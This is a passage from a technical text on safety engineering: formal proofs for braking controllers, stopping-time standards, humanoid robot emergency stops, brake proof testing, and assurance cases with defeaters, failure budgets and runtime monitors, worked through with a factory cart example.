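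For about four seconds, the pilots could not use the elevators and ailerons, which control pitch and roll. The first officer commanded full nose-down, but the control surfaces gave "no direct response", according to the Airbus analysis quoted in Gulf Times' *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows* (2026). The hydraulic systems then recovered, and the flight continued to Delhi.

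Telangana Today's *AI's Phuket-Delhi plane faced multiple hydraulic failures* (2026) reports from the same analysis that at least two pressure switches showed low pressure, which led to the loss of the actuators. The pressure may have fallen, or the switches may have been wrong. Airbus asked the airline to test the hydraulics and the sensors. If the switches were wrong, a faulty measurement disabled actuators that could still have moved.

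According to the preliminary report, the aircraft was flying with a known defect in its power transfer unit, which lets two of the three hydraulic systems support each other. Fluid cannot pass between the three systems, so losing them all within four seconds suggests a common cause. Nobody has identified one yet, and investigators have taken components and fluid samples for testing.

### A proof that allows for weak brakes

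A safety proof can hold for a brake whose force varies if the proof assumes only the minimum force the brake will always deliver. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) does this for a car on a single highway lane. KeYmaera X is a program that checks proofs about machines that move continuously while their controllers act in steps.

Let the car follow another at a distance d, measured between the same points on both cars. Its speed is v, and it can always brake at b or harder. The car in front has speed w and may brake as hard as B. Both cars have length L. If the following car brakes now, it stays clear as long as

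v²/(2b) + L < d + w²/(2B)

The condition compares where the two cars come to rest. If the controller wants to accelerate at a rate a instead, it may not get another chance to brake for T seconds. The left side then grows by

(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)

The second bracket is the distance the car covers in that time. The term a/b accounts for the longer braking distance from the higher speed. With no acceleration and a stationary obstacle, the two terms for the following car's movement add up to vT + v²/(2b), the same expression as in the cart's stop distance.

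Uncertainty about the brakes makes the required gap between cars much larger. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the car in front can brake at 6 m/s², and the following car's controller runs at least once a second. If the following car is also guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s², it needs a gap of 30 m plus one car length to hold its speed. If only 4 m/s² is guaranteed, it needs 67.5 m plus one car length.

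The theorem covers trips of any length. Reaction time and braking may vary from moment to moment, as long as the controller runs at least every T seconds and the brake delivers at least b. The proof is therefore more robust than the cruise-control rule discussed earlier, which was safe only if the car braked at exactly its maximum.

### The simulator that did not match

The organisers of the ABZ 2025 case study set the task and supplied a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and some trained networks. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the supplied configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by one step of 5 m/s, and a simpler controller then drove the car towards that target. A car moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s.

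The proof uses braking as its fallback, so in this configuration the fallback could cause a collision. The theorem was still true but did not apply to the simulated car.

Prebet and colleagues changed the configuration so that a network could directly brake, coast or accelerate, and trained a new network. They then used a verifier to find every region of situations in which the network chose a command the proof did not permit, and simulated an example from each region. They repeated the analysis on a second network, trained with more hard braking by other cars and with 80% of training runs starting in situations where a crash was still avoidable.

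| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with unsafe commands | about 15,000 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Crashes from those examples in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those examples when the car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs when the car in front brakes hard | 996 | 0 |

The first network crashed in almost all of the 1,000 sampled runs, even though a crash was still avoidable at the start of each. It crashed because in training its brakes had always delivered full power, although the specification allowed for less, and the cars in front had rarely braked hard. When a monitor based on the proof replaced its unsafe commands, the same network completed 1,000 such runs without a crash.

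A test without crashes can be misleading. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 runs, but the verifier's examples led to thousands. The crash counts do not show which network is safer overall, because each network has its own examples, and these are not a sample of normal driving.

Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with hard braking ahead, the simulated car crashed even when the researchers made it perform an emergency stop. These crashes happened because the simulator moved the cars in short steps and treated their speed as constant within each step. With shorter steps, they disappeared, while almost all of the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

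For example, the cart's true braking distance from 2 m/s is 1.0 m. A simulator with steps of 0.1 s that uses the speed at the start of each step gives 1.1 m, which could produce a false collision. Using the speed at the end of each step gives 0.9 m, which could hide a real collision. With steps of 0.01 s, the error shrinks to 0.01 m in either direction.

Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model may be at fault. Neither the specification nor the simulator is a measurement of a real car, so the cart's engineers need to send a real "block" at full speed and record how the cart slows down. That test would expose a brake command that has the wrong meaning or produces too little force.

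### The time between a fault and harm

The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. Built-in checks must detect the fault and the system must respond before that time runs out.

Suppose the cart's main brake fails to respond when an obstacle is 1.4 m away. At 2 m/s, the cart would reach the obstacle in 0.7 s. It needs 1.0 m to stop, so full braking must begin by 0.20 s, which is when the main brake should have gripped. A backup brake that grips after 0.69 s is too late to prevent the collision. The engineer therefore has to count back from the 0.20 s limit rather than from the collision.

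The 0.2 m margin considered earlier would move the deadline to 0.30 s. If the backup brake also takes 0.10 s to grip, the controller has to trigger it at 0.20 s, when the main brake's failure first becomes visible, which leaves no time to detect the failure. Applying both brakes at every stop would be better.

Measured stopping times also determine how far people must stay from a machine. ISO 13855, the standard for placing safeguards such as light curtains (rows of beams that detect anyone passing through), uses a simple formula, which Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, summarise as

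S = KT + C

S is the minimum distance between the safeguard and the hazard. K is a person's approach speed, 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm. T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for how far part of the body can pass through the beams before the curtain reacts. C equals 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects, and cannot be negative.

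For a machine that stops in 0.3 s behind a curtain with a d of 30 mm, S is 480 + 128 = 608 mm. If wear adds 0.1 s to the stopping time, the curtain has to stand 160 mm further away. The stopping time measured at installation therefore needs an allowance for the worst condition the machine will reach before its next inspection.

The formula assumes that the hazard stays in one place. If a person is moving towards the cart, the gate's threshold must also cover the distance they travel before the cart stops. For someone approaching at 1.6 m/s and a stopping time of up to 1.2 s, the threshold would have to rise from 1.5 m to 3.42 m.

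### When cutting power makes a robot fall

A fixed robot arm can usually reach its safe state by losing power, because its brakes then close and hold it in place. A walking robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. Its safe state is standing in balance, which requires power, working sensors and a running balance controller.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens examined this problem with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that carried small cubes around a 3 by 1.5 m cell. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone crossed it or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent a stop signal by radio using PROFIsafe. The signal went to the robot's computer, an ordinary Linux machine without a safety rating, where a program sent the balance controller a halt request.

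| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Safety input passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms, or timeout by 192 ms |
| Robot's computer handles the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced halt | 300–1,000 ms |

The researchers add up the longest times, with 39 ms for the radio, to get a worst case of about 1.1 s. But the radio may take up to 192 ms before the robot treats the link as lost and stops by itself. That raises the total to 1.27 s, and someone walking towards the robot covers another 0.24 m in the extra time.

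The researchers also deliberately cut the connection in four ways, such as switching off the radio access point, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand in all 12 trials, after 0.5 to 1.3 s. The slowest stop took longer than the 1.1 s worst case. With T at 1.3 s, the ISO 13855 formula gives a distance of at least 2.08 m, more than the length of the cell's shorter side, even before any allowance for the robot walking towards the curtain. Twelve trials without a fall are also weak evidence that the robot keeps its balance, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a fall in about one stop in five.

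The mechanical halt takes up most of the total time. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in mid-step first has to put its foot down in the right place, and it may fall if it stops too abruptly. The safety distance therefore has to be based on the phase of the step in which stopping takes longest. Ding and colleagues left measurements of stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

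Ding and colleagues compared the cell with a Siemens emergency-stop design that cuts a machine's power with two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches). That design has a calculated rate of 7.35e-9 dangerous failures per hour, including 1.45e-9 for the contactors. Engineers can use the same method for the humanoid's light curtain and safety controller, but they cannot complete the calculation because nobody has established a failure rate or diagnostic coverage for the robot's computer, its balance controller or the connection between them. Ding and colleagues therefore claim no safety rating for the whole system.

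Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that an emergency stop that locks a fixed arm's brakes can also cause harm by leaving a person clamped. Control software cannot reduce the peak force in the first 10 to 20 ms of an impact, but it can relieve the pressure that follows. Their software can switch an arm in less than 0.1 ms to a mode in which the motors support only the arm's own weight, so that a person can push it away. This mode needs power and a working controller, whereas the main advantage of a locked brake is that it needs neither.

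The right response can also depend on where the danger is. In the highway proof, a car with another car behind it avoids a collision by accelerating. The cart's proof covers only obstacles ahead, so braking is always the right response in the model. In a real factory, another vehicle may be following the cart, and a person pinned against a rack by a stopped cart needs a way to release the brake by hand. The release lever is another way to disable the brake, so the cart should not drive until someone has returned the lever to its normal position.

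### Proof tests

Proof testing means operating a safety device periodically to reveal failures that normal operation hides. ("Proof" here means a trial, not a mathematical proof.) The cart needs such tests if its motor normally slows it and the brake acts only in an emergency, because a broken spring might go unnoticed for months.

Suppose that hidden failures of the brake occur at a rate of 1e-6 per hour and that a real need for an emergency stop arises once every 100 hours. If a test every T hours finds and repairs any failure, the brake is out of order for a share of about 1e-6 × T/2 of the time, by the same reasoning as for the CRC checker's self-test. The rate of unmet stop demands is then

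1e-6 × (T/2) × 0.01 per hour

Testing once a year (T = 8,760 hours) gives 4.4e-5 per hour, about 440 times the cart's whole target of 1e-7. Testing every 8 hours gives 4e-8 per hour.

The yearly figure includes repeated misses by the same broken brake, about 44 for each failure. In practice, the first collision would probably lead to a repair. If it always does, the collision rate cannot exceed the brake failure rate, so with yearly testing it is about 1e-6 per hour, still ten times the target.

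| Time between tests | All unmet demands per hour | First unmet demand per failure, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.4e-5 | 9.9e-7 |
| One month | 3.7e-6 | 8.6e-7 |
| One week | 8.4e-7 | 5.2e-7 |
| One day | 1.2e-7 | 1.1e-7 |
| 8 hours | 4.0e-8 | 3.9e-8 |

Even a daily test misses the target. A test every 8 hours, or once a shift, uses 40 of the 100 FIT. With 30 FIT for the gate's electronics and 1 FIT for the bus, 29 FIT remain for the range sensor.

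These figures assume that the test finds every failure, but a test at light load can miss some. If the brake has lost half its force and delivers 500 N, an operator who tests the empty cart sees it slow at 2.5 m/s², above the required 2 m/s². With a full load, the same brake slows the cart at only 1 m/s², and the cart hits an obstacle at 1.4 m/s. If the operator also tests at 0.5 m/s, the brake absorbs 25 J instead of 1,000 J, so the test shows almost nothing about how the pads behave when hot.

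Suppose that the light test finds 90% of hidden failures and that only a yearly test at full load finds the rest. Counting one unmet demand per failure, the rate is

0.9 × 3.9e-8 + 0.1 × 9.9e-7 ≈ 1.3e-7 per hour

The brake's failure rate alone now exceeds the target for the whole safety function. A daily full-load test would lower the rate to about 4.6e-8, but few factories would load a cart with 300 kg every morning to test its brake. The calculation is pessimistic because it treats a weak brake as no brake at all, even though many stops leave stopping distance to spare.

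A more practical test closes the brake at the start of each shift and has the motor push against it with the equivalent of 1,000 N at the wheels. If the wheels turn, the cart stays out of service. The gate should trigger the test with a real "block", so that it exercises the message, the brake controller and the magnet's switching circuit as well as the pads. The test would detect the brake that had lost half its force, even on an empty cart. It would not show how soon the brake grips at 2 m/s, how well hot pads hold, or whether the floor further down the aisle is oily.

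## How an assurance case tests and bounds each assumption

In the assurance case, every assumption in the proof has to become a claim that someone can check. Engineers use the case to decide whether the brake needs another test besides the one at the start of each shift. That depends on how likely the brake is to grip too late and how much of the target failure rate the other parts already account for.

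### From assumption to claim

So far, A4 states only that the brake grips within 0.10 s and slows the cart by at least 2 m/s². To make this checkable, the engineer adds the evidence for it, the conditions in which it holds, a person responsible for it, and an observation that would refute it. The evidence is the shift test and a series of fully loaded stops from 2 m/s. The claim holds for a total mass of up to 500 kg on a level floor with a friction coefficient of at least 0.2, and the maintenance manager is responsible for it. The claim would be refuted if a cart moving at 2 m/s travelled more than 1.2 m after the controller switched off the magnet, because a cart whose brake meets both limits travels at most 0.2 m before the brake grips and 1.0 m afterwards.

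| | Evidence | Holds only with | Owner | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, range error | Readings against measured targets, supplier's failure data | A clean lens and obstacles at beam height | Sensor supplier | A reading more than 0.10 m too long |
| A2, stop rule | Equivalence check, test of all 4,096 readings, fault injection | This netlist, with clock and voltage within limits | Gate designer | A "permit" at 1,500 mm or less |
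| A3, command | CRC analysis, delay measurements, cutting the cable | Fixed message length, at most one corrupted message in a million | Network engineer | The magnet still on more than 0.05 s after the cut |
| A4, brake | Fully loaded stops, shift test | Up to 500 kg, level floor, friction of at least 0.2 | Maintenance manager | A stop longer than 1.2 m |
| A5, speed and obstacle | Speed-limiter tests, records of who enters the aisle | An aisle closed to pedestrians | Factory manager | A speed above 2 m/s, or a person walking towards a moving cart |
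| A6, design two only | Staged encounters beside the racks | The camera, lighting and work clothes used in the tests | Classifier's developer | More misses than the stated rate allows |

A6 needed rewording to fit the table. It originally stated that the classifier reports every person present, which one missed worker would refute. The engineer can defend only a claim about how often the classifier misses someone.

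### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). A goal is a claim. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and a solution refers to a piece of evidence. Context nodes define terms and operating conditions.

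The top goal of the cart's assurance case is "The cart has at most 1e-7 dangerous failures per hour", and its context is a level aisle, a secured load and design one. The strategy is to argue from the stop proof. The subgoals cover the correctness of the proof, each of A1 to A5, and the claim that no other assumption matters. The solutions are the proof files, test reports and failure data.

GSN also has a symbol for assumptions. Adelard, which makes software for assurance cases, describes an assumption as a proposition without support in the argument. In SCSC's mapping of GSN to a related standard, an assumption is a claim with the status "assumed". The engineer can therefore start with five assumptions and turn each into a goal as evidence arrives. Any still assumed when the cart is ready for use need a deliberate decision.

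Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, recommend separating the argument that a measure reduces risk from the argument that the evidence for it is trustworthy. For the brake, the risk argument is that braking at 2 m/s² is enough to stop the cart in time. The confidence argument covers, for example, who calibrated the speed sensor in the tests and whether the test floor resembled the aisle.

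### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types according to what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. A technician measures 1.6 m/s² in a fully loaded stop.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. All the test carts had new brake pads.
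- An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The tests were sound, but they took place on dry concrete, so they do not show that the cart stops on an oily floor.

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched papers from 2004 to 2024 to find out which defeaters occur in practice. They obtained six safety arguments from ten papers, including arguments of their own about small drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven categories.

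| Category | Example for a small drone | A similar doubt about the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | It has flown before, so every part works | It has never hit anyone, so the brake works |
| Context | Strong wind drains the battery | Oil has leaked onto the floor |
| Validity of evidence | Wind tests did not include turbulence | Brake tests used an empty cart |
| Requirements | The diagnostics do not cover the radio | Nobody set limits for the gate's supply voltage |
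| Structure | One electrical fault disables several parts | Both gates share a regulator |
| Adversary | Someone jams the radio | Someone steals the key for signing a "permit" |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen effect confuses obstacle detection | The range sensor over-reads for a reason nobody has considered |

The logical fallacies alone have 18 subtypes, taken from an earlier classification. The taxonomy is a useful checklist, but six arguments are too few to show how common each category is. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and warn that reviewers who keep to a fixed list may overlook new kinds of doubt.

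Engineers have to keep track of defeaters after finding them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and derives 16 criteria for recording a defeater. A card covers who raised the doubt and their expertise, where the doubt applies, what it assumes, how serious it is, what reduces it, what risk remains, and when someone should review it. A card for oil in the aisle might list the leaking press as the source, daily cleaning as the remedy, a leak just after cleaning as the remaining risk, and any new machine beside the aisle as the reason to reopen the question. The team has tried the cards on two systems but has not yet tested them with other users.

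*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a scheme that summarises progress by counting how many defeaters, or doubts, have been resolved. A case with 12 defeaters, 11 of them resolved, scores 11|12. The score gives every defeater equal weight, so it would be the same whether the open one concerned a missing signature or an untested brake.

### Assurance 2.0

Engineers who build an assurance case want it to succeed, so they tend to interpret evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter method to counter this bias. Each step must be deductive as far as possible, meaning the smaller claims together guarantee the larger one. Anything else the step relies on becomes an explicit side-claim. In the cart's case, "A1 to A5 hold, so the cart is safe" needs the side-claim that the list of assumptions is complete. A hazard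 analysis and a comparison with the wiring diagram can support this side-claim.

The method also separates what a test measured from what the engineer concludes. For example, "The cart stopped within 1.2 m in 50 tests" is a measured claim, while "The brake will meet A4 in service" is the useful claim. Inferring the second from the first requires the side-claim that load, temperature and floor in the tests were at least as demanding as in the factory.

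Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe several ways to judge how strongly evidence E supports a claim C. One of them, which dates from wartime codebreaking, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The log-likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the evidence E is a successful stop with an empty cart. As the previous section showed, a brake that has lost half its force passes this test, just as a good one does. Both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is 0, so the test can't detect that fault, however often the technician repeats it. With a full load, the good brake might pass 99% of the time and the weak one 5%. The ratio is then about 20, so a pass is strong evidence against that fault.

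The engineers then search for defeaters. A separate team can write a countercase, which argues that the cart will hit someone. One good argument is enough for this team, so the original team has to answer all of them. For every defeater, the engineers must show it is mistaken, change the cart or the case, or accept it as a residual doubt. They may stop when they believe no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a case indefeasible.

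Small residual doubts can add up. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a program checker that leaves some questions for people to review by hand. Ten such questions may be acceptable, but a hundred may not.

### A bound that needs no independence

The proof shows that if A1 to A5 hold, and the proof and its model are right, the cart cannot hit an obstacle. Every collision therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail, so

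P(harm) ≤ P(A1 fails) + … + P(A5 fails) + P(proof or model is wrong)

The sum cannot understate the risk, even if the failures are related, provided that each figure includes failures from shared causes. For example, a voltage dip that disables both the range sensor and the gate appears in the figures for A1 and A2, so the sum counts it twice and overstates the risk. Independence still matters within a single figure, such as the failure rate for a gate with two channels.

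At rates this small, the probability of a failure in any one hour is practically equal to the hourly failure rate, so the engineer can add the rates. The figures for the gate, bus and brake come from derivations in the earlier sections. The range sensor's figure is another assumption, of the kind a supplier might provide.

| | Dangerous failures per hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 3e-8 | Raw rate of 1e-6, 97% diagnostic coverage |
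| Bus | 1e-9 | 1% of the target |
| Brake | 5e-8 | 4e-8 with a test every shift, plus 1e-8 for failures the test misses |
| Range sensor | 1e-8 | Supplier's figure |
| Total | 9.1e-8 | |
| Left from the target of 1e-7 | 9e-9 | |

The brake's extra 1e-8 is a small allowance. If only a yearly full-load test finds the failures that the shift test misses, the shift test has to detect nearly 99% of all hidden failures to stay within it. The case therefore needs evidence for that detection rate too.

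The remaining 9e-9 has to cover A5, causes that nobody listed, and errors in the proof. A5 alone could far exceed it. If someone walks towards the moving cart once every 100 hours, A5 fails at a rate of 1e-2 per hour. Most of these people will step aside, so the engineer may count only the encounters that end in a collision. Those would have to be fewer than one in a million. The factory can close the aisle to pedestrians, or the designer can raise the gate's threshold to 3.42 m, which allows for someone approaching at 1.6 m/s. Either change replaces A5 with an assumption that is easier to defend, but a forced door or a running worker could still violate the new assumption.

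### The chance that the argument is wrong

An error in the proof differs from a broken brake because it has no hourly rate. If the equations omit something important, they have omitted it since the first day, on every cart. The engineer can only estimate how likely such an error is and how dangerous the cart would be if there were one. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two estimates:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

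P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the failure rate if it is correct, and R₂ is the failure rate if it is wrong. For the cart, R₁ is 9.1e-8. If a wrong argument would mean one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (R₂ = 1e-5), the engineer has to be about 99.9% sure of the argument to keep R within 1e-7, even if A5 contributes nothing. If R₂ is 1e-6, the engineer has to be about 99% sure.

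Justifying 99.9% confidence in any argument about a real machine is hard, and lowering R₂ may be easier. For example, a soft bumper that cuts the motor's power on contact would make many collisions harmless, whatever mistake caused them, even though the stop proof doesn't rely on it.

The sum bound also applies to degrees of belief, where Bloomfield and Rushby call it the sum of doubts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied it to part of a safety case for the claim that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each of seven components. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about future events.

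Bloomfield and Rushby proposed this calculation but no longer recommend it for general use, because adding evidence can lower the confidence it gives. Suppose tests give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90% confidence in the same claim. Adding the doubts of 5% and 10% reduces confidence to 85%. If the two methods miss errors independently, we should multiply the doubts instead, which gives 99.5% confidence. This objection does not affect the cart's budget, because the cart needs its sensor, gate, bus and brake all to work, so each adds another way to fail rather than more evidence for the same claim.

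### How much testing can show

Suppose a classifier misses a person with probability p in each trial. The probability that it misses nobody in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a miss, the engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

With 30,000 images and no misses, the upper bound on the miss probability is 1e-4. If a worker steps out from behind a rack once an hour, that bound allows one missed worker per 10,000 hours, a thousand times the cart's whole target. Staying within the remaining 9e-9 per hour would require such encounters to happen only about once every 11,000 hours, or less than once in two and a half years for one cart.

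Even the bound of 1e-4 is easy to lose:

- The images may not be independent. If they are 100 video frames of each of 300 encounters, the number of trials is closer to 300, and the bound rises to 1e-2.
- The developer may have tried more than once. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody minds the failures along the way. A developer who retrains the classifier after every miss and runs the same images again has not shown a rate of 1e-4.
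- The labels may be wrong. If the people who labelled the images overlooked the same half-hidden workers as the classifier, the test will count those misses as correct answers.

Testing the whole cart is no easier. Demonstrating a rate of 1e-7 per hour takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or seven and a half years for the fleet of a thousand. Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar calculation for airliners, which may have at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, its chance of running another n hours without failure is about 50%. Even a 50% chance that an airliner will run a billion hours without catastrophic failure would therefore take a billion hours of testing to establish, or around 115,000 years.

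Regulators nevertheless certify aircraft, because engineers also have evidence from careful design and verification. If that evidence makes them 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, n hours without failure make it likely that the next 10n hours will also pass without a critical failure. They can also begin with a few aircraft and use that experience to justify flying more. The same reasoning could help with the cart's gate, since its specification is short and engineers can check all its inputs. Engineers can't start with the same confidence in the classifier, because nobody believes that it makes no mistakes.

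Another advantage of hardware is that engineers can break its failure rate into parts and test each one. To support the gate's rate of 3e-8 per hour directly, they would need 100 million failure-free hours. Instead, they can run 1,000 gates for 3,000 hours each, about four months. If none fails, the test supports a raw rate of 1e-6 per hour. They can then inject 100 randomly chosen faults. If the built-in checks detect every one, the 3/n rule supports a coverage of 97%. Multiplying the raw rate by the 3% of faults that the checks may miss gives 3e-8. The raw rate and the coverage each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the sum bound gives at least 90% confidence in the result. If the checks miss three of the 100 faults, the data support a coverage of only about 92%, and the gate's rate rises to about 8e-8.

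Suppliers can also combine records from thousands of identical parts in different machines, since a regulator wears out in much the same way in a cart as in a lift. A classifier's miss rate, however, depends on the scene, so records from a brightly lit warehouse are little evidence of how often it will miss people in a dim aisle. Breaking the miss rate into parts also works less well than it does for hardware. A second detector might find 99% of the people the first one misses in ordinary images, yet both could miss a worker in dark clothing behind a rack.

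### Assumptions of use

Suppliers provide most of the evidence in the cart's case, although they may know nothing about the cart. A chip maker develops a gate for many possible machines and has to guess how customers will use it. It lists these guesses in a safety manual as assumptions of use. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, calls a component developed this way a safety element out of context. The integrator, the company that builds the machine, has to show that each assumption is true of that machine.

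For the cart, the gate's manual might state that the 97% coverage applies only if the integrator's software runs a self-test every 0.05 s, and the brake's manual might state that the 0.10 s delay applies only with a switching circuit that quickly stops the current in the coil. Both conditions are reasonable but easy to overlook. An engineer who copies "97%" from a data sheet into the budget may never see the page about the self-test. If coverage without the test is 90%, the gate alone uses up the whole target, even though the supplier's figure was correct.

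The handover can also fail when both companies know about a condition. The brake supplier may expect the integrator to choose a suitable switching circuit, while the integrator assumes the circuit is part of the brake. Each company's assurance case is then complete under that company's assumption, but nobody has tested the delay with the circuit installed in the cart. Stopping the finished cart once with a full load would reveal the problem.

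Engineers can mark such gaps in GSN. According to Adelard, an explicit assumption can indicate that another party will deal with a claim. SCSC's mapping also lets an engineer flag a goal that needs support from a contract between separate parts of the argument. The integrator can then search for every flagged goal and refuse to release the cart until each has an owner and evidence.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a third-party supplier may update an AI model outside the system owner's control, so the owner cannot assume that the assessed version stays in use. In design two, such an update would invalidate the evidence for A6. The integrator should therefore store an approved version of the classifier on the cart and block automatic updates.

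### What the standards require

No standard specifies how the cart's engineer should prove A6, though several affect the form of the argument. IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and IEC 62061, from which the cart's target comes, applies its approach to machinery. The methods IEC 61508 recommends suit conventional hardware and software. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, explains that AI developers use very different methods and must fill the resulting gap with alternative safety arguments. The guide supplements IEC 61508 and cautions that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

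ISO 26262 defines safety for road vehicles as the absence of unreasonable risk. It distinguishes arguments about the product, such as a measured stopping distance, from arguments about the process, such as who reviewed the design. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Loba and colleagues read it as supporting their view that developers need a coherent argument, not just a collection of evidence. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, contains criteria for judging a safety case but no procedure for building one.

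ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that sorts uses of AI by their role, gives guidance but no requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements.

Design one is much easier to fit into this framework. Its safety function consists of a sensor, a gate, a bus and a brake, all of which the conventional standards cover. The developer of design two would have to persuade an assessor with an argument that has no settled model.

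### False precision

Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy includes pseudo-precision as a logical fallacy. Their example is a drone declared safe because the forecast gusts are 17.9 m/s and the limit is 18 m/s. A critic could raise the same objection to the cart's safety claim, since its calculated rate is 9.1e-8 and its target is 1e-7. If the gate's diagnostic coverage is 94% instead of 97%, the total rises to 1.21e-7 and the cart misses its target.

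The best-known criticism of calculating confidence in an assurance case comes from Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 published methods. By changing the examples published with the methods, they got implausible results from every one. In one example, which Bloomfield and Rushby recount, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%. In other methods, 19 well-supported claims could outweigh one that was almost certainly false.

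The sum bound avoids this defect because it is close to 1 whenever one assumption is almost certain to fail, whatever the other figures are. It can still give a false sense of safety if the engineer enters a guess for one part and leaves out another.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can mislead. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the space shuttle's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Words can mislead too, and officials' different understandings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore calculate confidence only after they have checked the logic and dealt with the defeaters, and they use the result mainly to compare options and find weak points. Barrett and colleagues found credible numbers hard to produce, but thought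 that trying could improve the case.

This is also the best use of the cart's budget. The difference between 9.1e-8 and 1e-7 is too small to be meaningful, but the table shows that a better checksum would be pointless, since the bus contributes about 1% of the total and the brake contributes more than half. But if the gate's coverage is really 94%, the gate contributes more than the brake, so the engineer should inject more faults into the gate before paying for a better brake.

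## Checking the assumptions during operation

The evidence in the assurance case describes the cart, the aisle and the classifier as they were when engineers tested them. Afterwards the brake pads wear, the factory changes its lamps, and workers get darker jackets. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) lists similar reasons why evidence about a learned component becomes outdated: its inputs drift away from the test data, requirements change, and new technology around it invalidates old assumptions. A runtime monitor addresses this by comparing an assumption with measurements while the machine works.

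### What the cart can measure and what it has to infer

A timer in the brake controller measures the age of each "permit" directly, and a wheel sensor measures the speed. No sensor measures whether an obstacle is standing still, so the gate can only infer this from successive range readings.

When the cart travels at 2 m/s, the gap to a stationary obstacle shrinks by 0.10 m in the 0.05 s between readings. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the cart at 1.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 0.18 m. The difference of 0.08 m is smaller than the sensor's permitted error of 0.10 m, so two readings cannot establish whether the obstacle is moving. Over ten intervals the difference grows to 0.80 m, but by then the cart and the person are 1.8 m closer together.

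| | What the cart can check | Measured or inferred | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, range error | Disagreement between two range sensors | Inferred | Brake |
| A2, stop rule | Disagreement between two copies of the gate | Inferred | Brake |
| A3, command | Age of the latest "permit" | Measured | Brake |
| A4, brake | Loss of speed during a stop | Inferred | Lower the speed limit |
| A5, speed | Wheel speed | Measured | Brake |
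| A5, obstacle | Successive range readings | Inferred | Brake |
| A6, design two only | Lighting and other conditions that affect the classifier | Inferred | Keep to 0.5 m/s |

A6 is the hardest to check because the classifier gives no signal when it misses something. The cart can check only whether conditions resemble those in which the classifier performed well.

### ModelPlex

A monitor has to detect that the machine is leaving the conditions assumed in the proof while there is still time to act, so an alarm that sounds when the cart touches an obstacle comes too late. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from the proved model.

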